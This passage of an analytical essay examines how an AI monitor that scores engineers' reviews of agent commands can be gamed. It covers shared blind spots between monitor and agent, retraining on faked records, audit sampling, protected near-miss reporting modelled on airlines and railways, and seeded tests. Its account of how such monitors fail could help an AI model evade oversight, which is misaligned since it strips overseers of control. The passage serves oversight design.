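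*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to software security. The chance that a flaw gets past both the builder and the tester is the product of their error rates plus a covariance, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same cases. In the engineer's example, the covariance is zero when the two checks are independent and 16 percentage points when they miss exactly the same commands.

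Even without gaming, people and monitors normally miss some of the same faults, because some faults are hard for both to spot. There was a little of this in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, where the classifier missed 12 per cent of the dangerous commands that people approved, but only 4 per cent of those that people blocked. Together, people and the classifier missed 10.4 per cent of all the dangerous commands, barely fewer than the classifier alone.

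Many hospitals require two nurses to check a child's medicine, and these checks have long had a version of the same problem. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 3,563 doses for which a double-check was compulsory. Nurses double-checked 93.5 per cent of them, but checked only 1 per cent independently. In nearly all the other checks, one nurse shared information that could influence the second. The study found no clear link between these compulsory double-checks and fewer errors, although each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

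The nurses may have had reasons other than laziness. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that nurses lacked the time and colleagues for separate checks. Some also saw no point in rechecking a familiar dose that "was right on Wednesday".

Checks are hard to keep independent even when people try. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* is a 2026 trial in which 82 nurses did simulated medicine rounds with planted errors. They caught 66.3 per cent of the errors when one nurse checked and 77.7 per cent when two checked separately, but two fully independent checks would have caught about 89 per cent. Early-career nurses caught 26 per cent more errors alone than as the first of two checkers, so they seem to have relaxed when they knew a colleague would check after them. Experienced nurses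 came much closer to independence, catching 82.5 per cent in pairs when the most one could expect was about 86 per cent. Engineers who count on the monitor to catch their mistakes might relax too.

The monitor may also share weaknesses with the AI agent. If a company builds both on the same model, the monitor may miss the problem with a command for the same reason the agent proposed it. Ghanem says nobody has tested this hypothesis across building, defending and testing software, but cites research in which AI models' errors became more alike as the models improved.

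### Retraining on gamed records

A company will probably retrain its monitor as the work changes, and the easiest training data to get are reviews the current monitor has already scored. Suppose an engineer writes a detailed reason without checking the command, and the monitor passes the review. That review becomes an example of good work in the next round of training, which makes the new monitor a little more likely to pass similar fakes. Staff then have less reason to be honest.

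*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) analyses a similar process mathematically, using college admissions as an example. A model is first trained on four past applicants, two of them qualified. The next four applicants prepare with the model in mind, and three become qualified, but the model accepts all four and labels them as qualified. After the college adds two applicants labelled by people, 70 per cent of the training examples are labelled as qualified, up from 50 per cent, so the next model accepts applicants more readily.

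Under Xie and Zhang's assumptions, the acceptance rate rises in every round. If human labels are scarce enough, the model eventually accepts everyone. In their simulations, one human label for every 20 from the model was often too few to prevent this. Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are qualified can fall, because applicants no longer need to improve as much to get in. These applicants do improve when they adapt to the model, so engineers who only faked their reviews would presumably widen the gap between the record and the work faster.

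Evidence from fraud detection is less alarming. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) mixed fraud into the data that a detector treated as legitimate, then refitted the detector. When fraud made up 5 per cent of that data, the detector's catch rate for one kind of disguised fraud fell from 80.5 to 68.2 per cent on one dataset but rose from 65.5 to 70.0 per cent on another. The detector still caught at least 92 per cent of three other kinds. The test refitted the detector only once, so it can't show what happens after many rounds.

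Fraud detectors also have an advantage over a compliance monitor. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) notes that when a detector passes a fraudulent transaction, the fraud eventually comes to light. A bank can then correct the label before retraining the detector. A careless review usually leaves no such trace, because most commands are harmless.

A retrained monitor can look accurate if the company tests it against the old records. In a simulated task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who stole orders. It learned from labels based on an automated risk system's past decisions and confirmed theft cases, and scored 0.932 against them, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the labels were reliable in only one direction, so the score measured how well the model matched imperfect records, not how well it found thieves. The prompt had recommended these labels,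 so the problem lies more in the data than in the model's judgement.

New labels from people can repair some of the damage from gaming. In *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024), every fraud model improved when people labelled some of the transactions. An AI company could get such labels from an independent audit.

### What 200 records can reveal

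Suppose auditors properly recheck 200 reviews chosen at random and find that 70 of them, or 35 per cent, fell short. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.066

The true failure rate is therefore probably between 28 and 42 per cent, and actual compliance between 58 and 72 per cent. These ranges are wide, but they are enough to reject the monitor's recorded compliance figure of 93 per cent. The auditors can also use that figure to estimate g, the share of failures that staff disguise, at roughly 75 to 83 per cent.

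An audit of this size is much worse at detecting a gradual decline. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in actual compliance from 70 to 65 per cent, the company would need to check nearly 1,400 reviews before the fall and as many after it. A sample of 200 also provides only ten reviews for each of 20 engineers, far too few to rank them.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in which records are sampled. If the auditors overlook a fifth of the failures, a measured failure rate of 35 per cent means a true rate of about 44 per cent, and checking more records in the same way won't correct the underestimate.

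### Is a gamed monitor better than none?

If nothing else changes, a monitor makes the work safer whenever it raises actual compliance, however much its record overstates that compliance. For example, if engineers properly did 60 per cent of the steps before the monitor arrived and 65 per cent afterwards, the company is better off, even though the record shows 93 per cent.

Attendance monitoring in Indian health care, which used simple devices rather than AI, shows how official records can hide absence. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a scheme in which rural nurses had to stamp a register three times a day. At clinics with one nurse, random visits in the first six months found the nurse present 59 per cent of the time on monitored days, compared with 30 per cent at clinics without the scheme. Over the next eight months, both figures were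 43 per cent. Official records for another group of nurses in the scheme showed no rise in absence, because excused days and "machine problems" had replaced attendance. Some of the machines appeared to have been damaged deliberately.

A thumbprint system in Karnataka did better, although officials rarely used its data to punish anyone and excused most of the doctors' absences. *The devil is in the details* (Dhaliwal and Hanna, 2017) found that the system raised staff presence by 14.7 per cent and that the share of babies with a low birth weight fell by 4.6 percentage points. But doctors' attendance did not improve, and women paid more to give birth, perhaps partly because staff charged extra to make up for being monitored. A monitor can also reduce forgery. *Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality* found that biometric tracking in tuberculosis clinics led to fewer false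 records and fewer interrupted treatments, and that the effect lasted.

The comparison changes if managers believe a false record and remove other safeguards. Suppose a dangerous command does harm only if the engineer skimps on the review and later safeguards, such as automated tests, also fail. Let s₀ be the share of dangerous commands that those safeguards miss before the monitor arrives, and s₁ the share they miss afterwards. The monitor now reduces harm only if:

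(1 − t₁)s₁ < (1 − t₀)s₀

With t₀ at 60 per cent and s₀ at 20 per cent, 8 per cent of dangerous commands do harm. The monitor raises actual compliance to 65 per cent, which cuts this to 7 per cent. Managers then see a score of 93 per cent and drop some of the tests, so the remaining safeguards miss 30 per cent. As a result, 10.5 per cent of dangerous commands do harm, more than before the company had a monitor. Managers who trust the score would calculate 0.07 × 0.30, or about 2 per cent, and think they had made the company cheaper to run and safer.

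BP's refinery in Texas City is a partial example of such false assurance. Contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record when the 2005 explosion happened, Insurance Journal (2012) reports. The chair of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated the explosion, said BP had fixated on injury rates as a measure of risk, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. In 2004, BP executives had challenged their refineries to cut budgets by another 25 per cent. Regulators relied on similar figures, and the board found that inspectors had focused on sites with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rarer disasters, CBS News reported.

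Even an accurate injury record could have misled people, because it measured everyday accidents and not the risk of an explosion. The record also can't fully explain the cuts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the refinery's vulnerability to cost-cutting that began in the 1990s, under its previous owner. Still, a good record may have made the later cuts easier to defend.

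## Which arrangements reduce gaming and keep reports coming?

An employer is less likely to get a false picture from a monitor if staff have little to fear from an honest record, and if the employer also has evidence that is beyond staff's control. Airlines, railways and airports have worked on both problems for decades. No published trial appears to have combined their methods with an AI monitor of safety compliance, so the argument for using them at an AI company is based on how people responded elsewhere.

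### Separating safety data from discipline

US airlines already use machines to record skilled staff at work under rules that limit punishment. In flight data monitoring, an airline analyses data from its aircraft to find unsafe patterns, such as landing approaches that are too fast. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), a federal rule, bars the regulator from using this data to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Programmes are voluntary, and the protection covers only those the regulator has approved (FAA, 2004). The rule does not restrict how airlines themselves use the data, so they usually agree with the pilots' union that only a "gatekeeper", normally a union member, can link a flight's data to its crew.

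Airline staff can also report their own mistakes through a protected programme, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes. The airline keeps the reports, and a committee of a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector reviews them. The committee tries to agree on whether to accept each report and what should follow, such as training or counselling. If it accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the person who made it, provided they complete whatever the committee asks for. If the members can't agree about an apparent violation, the inspector decides.

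The committee rejects reports of reckless or intentional violations, and it can reject a repeat of the same mistake. If a report appears to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, investigators and the airline can use all of it. In other rejected cases, the inspector passes on only basic facts, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and the FAA has to find its own evidence.

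Under this programme, an airline normally can't discipline an employee based on what they reported, but it can use evidence it obtained independently. An AI company that copied the programme would need to close this gap. Otherwise the rule would give engineers very little protection, because an AI monitor that reads every review would supply independent evidence of many of the mistakes they might report.

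Both airline programmes leave the data with the employer. Staff can instead report to the space agency NASA, which neither employs nor regulates them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and had received more than 1.1 million reports by 2013, according to *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019). It forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the responsible agencies with the names attached. For other reports, the FAA waives its penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and the agency has not found the person guilty of another in the past five years.

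American railways adapted this model in C3RS, their confidential system for reporting near misses. A worker sends a report to a neutral body, now NASA, which interviews the worker if necessary and removes names. A team of managers, union members and federal inspectors then looks for causes and recommends changes. C3RS also partly closes the gap in the airlines' programme. For some events that managers already know about, such as driving a train through a misaligned switch, workers can still be protected from discipline if they notify managers promptly and file a report.

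Ranney and colleagues studied four railways for five years each and found encouraging early results. Derailments fell by 20 to 41 per cent at three railways, disciplinary hearings fell at two, and injuries fell at one. But the researchers chose the safety measures separately for each site, which makes it easier to find an improvement somewhere. At one site, derailments fell only in periods when workers used the system heavily.

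A later evaluation was less favourable. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that railways in the programme sometimes had lower accident rates than others, but not consistently. They could not rule out other causes, such as safety measures the railways had introduced independently. C3RS may well reduce accidents, but nobody has shown by how much.

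Workers are slow to trust promises of confidentiality and protection from discipline. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a one-year trial at three terminals of a large freight railway. Over the first nine months, workers remained wary of these promises, and their reports often lacked the detail needed to analyse an event. The railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, which gave workers some reason to expect the same again. Multer and colleagues also found that only 50 to 60 per cent of workers responded when NASA called for more details, and that confidentiality was a weakness at smaller railways. Confidentiality would also be a weakness in an AI company's safety team, because colleagues in a small group can often guess who wrote a report.

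Protecting staff who report mistakes can also shelter carelessness. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) began with an FAA inspector's complaint that the airline programme had accepted a report about a fatal accident. The auditors found "inconsistent use and potential abuse", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2009), and wanted the FAA to stress that the programme was not an amnesty. The FAA's 2020 guidance excludes reckless conduct but, unlike NASA's system, does not list accidents as grounds for exclusion. An employer gives up little when it protects reports of mistakes it would never have discovered, but it gives up more when its monitor has already found them, which is a good reason to exclude recklessness and repeated violations.

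None of these programmes would deter an engineer who planned to steal a model, because a thief has no reason to report the theft. Security investigators therefore need their own channel and evidence, so that honest engineers can keep writing safety reports without fear of a search. A possible compromise, based on the airline committee's rules, is to give investigators the whole report when it points to sabotage, but only the date and the system involved when it points to recklessness.

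### Seeded tests that managers can't leak

Managers at the airport in Jackson could warn screeners about a covert test because they knew when the testers were coming. Airports also use threat image projection, in which a computer chooses when to test a screener. While the screener looks at an X-ray of a passenger's bag, the system sometimes adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

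The tests appear in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. They measure performance and also make apparent threats more common, which matters because people are worse at noticing things they rarely see. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, adding tests to 3 per cent of an engineer's reviews would make dangerous-looking commands about 30 times more common.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests that used real prohibited items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the artificial images had almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than for the artificial ones, so the score is better for comparing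 screeners than for estimating how many real threats they catch.

A fair score needs many tests. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance and not luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, for example, 200 give 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. The table shows how many images each screener needed in six months.

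| Reliability | Possible use | Images needed, first six months | Images needed, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions about a person | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Better for decisions about a person | 357 | 728 |

The number of images needed for a reliable score rose because screeners' scores bunched near the top, which made the screeners harder to tell apart. In the last six months, no screener saw the 728 images needed for a reliability of 0.9. An engineer who handles 250 reviews a week, with tests in 3 per cent of them, would take about six months to complete 200 tests. A team of 20 would complete 150 in a week, so an AI company could follow the team's performance long before it could fairly rank the engineers.

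Staff may learn to recognise the tests. About one in six projected images looks artificial, for instance because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything around it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on 600 such images. They estimated that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 per cent of the items instead of 11.7 per cent, a small difference. Screeners remembering the images could be a bigger problem. Scores in Buser and colleagues' study rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or more familiar with the images.

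An artificial command may be easier to recognise than an artificial bomb, because an engineer can look up whether the files it mentions exist. Test writers would therefore have to fit each command to the agent's real task. Anthropic's method of changing only the displayed text would keep the tests harmless. The company would also need to count the harmless commands that engineers block, because otherwise an engineer could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

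Ghanem proposes using seeded faults to test people who review AI systems' work. Employers would track the share of these faults each reviewer catches over time, including on tasks done without AI help. They would also compare how often reviewers overrule the AI with how often it is actually wrong, since a reviewer who never overrules a fallible system is probably not checking its work. Ghanem recommends keeping the faults confidential and changing them regularly. The proposal includes no experiment, and the best evidence for it comes from airports.

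Staff might also resent being tested. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports add rewards or penalties. For engineers, extra training seems a better first response than a penalty, which would give them more reason to share the answers.

### Audits and outcomes

Auditors who depend on the people they audit have a reason to be lenient. A reform in Gujarat made pollution audits more honest by assigning auditors to factories at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund and having other technicians recheck some of their readings. These changes were introduced together, so we can't tell which mattered most. An AI company could copy all of them by letting someone outside the engineering organisation choose the auditor, set the fee and arrange the rechecks.

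The auditor should judge each review before seeing the AI monitor's score. Ghanem cites research in which people relied less on an AI system's answer when they had to form their own judgement first. An auditor who sees the score first may just confirm it and miss the monitor's mistakes.

Auditors also need records that the engineers can't edit, just as inspectors needed a fuel receipt to expose a forged driving log. At an AI company, these might include a cloud provider's own logs, restored backups and customers' complaints. Such records can reveal damage from a command even if its review looked perfect.

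Because serious harm is rare, a company could also count milder outcomes, such as approved commands that someone later had to reverse. But if reversals lowered an engineer's score, the engineer might hesitate to reverse a bad command. The company should therefore use these counts to track the team, not to score individuals.

Audits take time. If a proper recheck takes six minutes, 200 rechecks take 20 hours. A company with a large safety budget can afford that, but the auditors must understand the code, and people who do are short of time. An auditor who doesn't could check only whether the paperwork was complete, which the monitor already does.

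### Workload, false flags and appeals

Limiting how long people check things at a stretch can help keep a workload achievable. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time to prevent their performance from declining, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The same research notes that little is known about how performance changes over time, so the limit is more a sensible precaution than a proven measure.

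*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists did a task similar to the engineer's. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their judgement, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI system's known weaknesses. The groups were small and the job was unfamiliar, so the study can suggest ways to design oversight but can't show how much those designs would improve performance.

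Ghanem would reserve human approval for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo. Software could run reversible, low-risk actions within limits that an accountable person has set, and people would audit a sample afterwards. Ghanem predicts that this would catch more errors than asking people to approve many actions one at a time, but has not tested this. The arrangement also means trusting software with more of the work. Reviewers who see fewer routine cases may lose skill, so Ghanem recommends regular practice without AI help.

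The company also has to limit false flags. If the engineer did 800 steps correctly each week and the monitor wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of them, the engineer would still get 16 false flags a week. A person should therefore check each flag before it affects anyone's score, which would also strengthen the incentive to be honest.

A right of appeal lets the engineer explain why a quick approval was correct, and each successful appeal gives the company a corrected example for improving the monitor. The evidence for appeals is indirect. Crowdworkers had more trouble with surveillance when they thought it ignored context, which an appeal could supply. But appeals take time, and they may favour people who argue well. They can also hide real failures if the person deciding them benefits from a low failure count, as happened with air traffic errors in Dallas. Someone outside the engineer's line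 of management should decide appeals, and the company should publish how many succeed.

### How much to tell staff

Employees can help design the monitor that checks their work. In the airline and railway programmes, employee representatives sit on the committees that review reports, and at the railways they also negotiate which events the programme covers. Ranney and colleagues concluded that C3RS needs active support from workers as well as managers to improve safety. An engineer who helps choose the scored steps could point out that one of them makes no sense for certain commands. The engineer could also argue for steps that are easy to pass, so the company should still have the final say on what counts as a proper review.

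Telling engineers how the monitor scores them can make gaming easier. If they know that reasons longer than 50 words score higher, they will write just over 50 words. Keeping the criteria secret seems less fair, and engineers can often work them out from their scores anyway. They may also guess wrong and waste effort on something that doesn't affect their scores.

Airport screeners know that projected images are used to measure their performance, but not which bag will contain the next one. An AI company could similarly publish what it monitors, what it expects of a good review, who sees the scores and what consequences they have, while keeping secret which reviews it will audit and which commands are tests. Random audits work even when everyone knows the rules. If auditors recheck 5 per cent of reviews at random, an engineer who fakes 20 reviews has a 64 per cent chance of having at least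 one of them rechecked.

This compromise is harder to apply to the monitor's detailed scoring rules. An AI monitor may not follow a fixed list that the company could publish, and a full list would help people write convincing fake reasons. Explaining each low score in terms of the published standard would probably give honest engineers most of what they need. It would also teach dishonest engineers something about how to get a better score, so the company can't rely on the monitor's score alone.

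### What the law allows

European and Californian law limits some of these choices. Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face, voice or typing rhythm, so it probably does not apply to an AI monitor that reads written reasons. It also does not cover detecting fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state rather than an emotion.

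The Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, and the engineer's monitor fits that description. An employer that uses such a system must tell workers and their representatives beforehand, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date is in force.

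The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already generally stops employers from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. This gives some legal force to a promise to keep safety data separate. Employees' consent is rarely enough to justify monitoring, because they can't easily refuse their employer. The law also restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. Where it permits them, a worker can usually ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result.

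In October 2025, California's governor vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have restricted the use of AI to discipline or dismiss workers. However, new regulations under the state's privacy law, which covers employees, took effect on 1 January 2026. From 1 January 2027, companies that use automated systems to decide on matters such as pay, promotion or dismissal without human involvement will have to notify the people affected and explain the decision if asked. They will also have to offer a way to opt out or, in some cases, to appeal to a person. A manager approving every score without examining it would not count as human involvement.

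### Applying the remedies to the engineer

To use these arrangements for the engineer's team of 20, the AI company could start by reducing the workload. At six minutes each, 250 proper reviews take 25 hours a week. If software handled the commands that are easy to undo, and the engineer reviewed only the 100 riskiest, the reviews would take ten hours. The company would audit a random sample of the commands that no person had reviewed.

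Fewer reviews also mean fewer tests. If an engineer does 100 reviews a week and 3 per cent contain seeded commands, completing 200 tests would take more than a year. Raising the rate to 8 per cent would cut this to about six months and take less than an hour of the engineer's time a week. The company could use the early results to improve training and to find kinds of dangerous command that the whole team misses. It should wait for many more results before judging one engineer.

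The monitor's detailed records would go to a few people who have no say over the engineer's pay or promotion, like the gatekeepers at airlines. Managers would see only results for the whole team. A manager might not learn for months that one engineer reviews badly, so the people who hold the records would need the authority to order training immediately, and to take the engineer off high-risk reviews if the problem continued.

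Suppose the engineer approves a command that starts to delete customer data, stops it in time and reports the near miss the same day. A committee that includes another engineer and someone from outside the company would review the report. The engineer would be protected from discipline even if the monitor had already recorded the mistake, unless there was evidence of recklessness or intent. The protection would not apply if the engineer stayed silent and an audit later found the mistake. The engineer therefore has a reason to report mistakes whether or not the monitor can detect them.

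Anonymity would be hard to guarantee in a team of 20, so the engineers would have to rely mainly on the promise not to punish them. The Federal Railroad Administration found that workers gain trust as they see that colleagues who report are not disciplined and that their reports lead to improvements. The railway trial suggests that building that trust could take more than a year, so receiving few reports in the first months would not be evidence that there had been few near misses.
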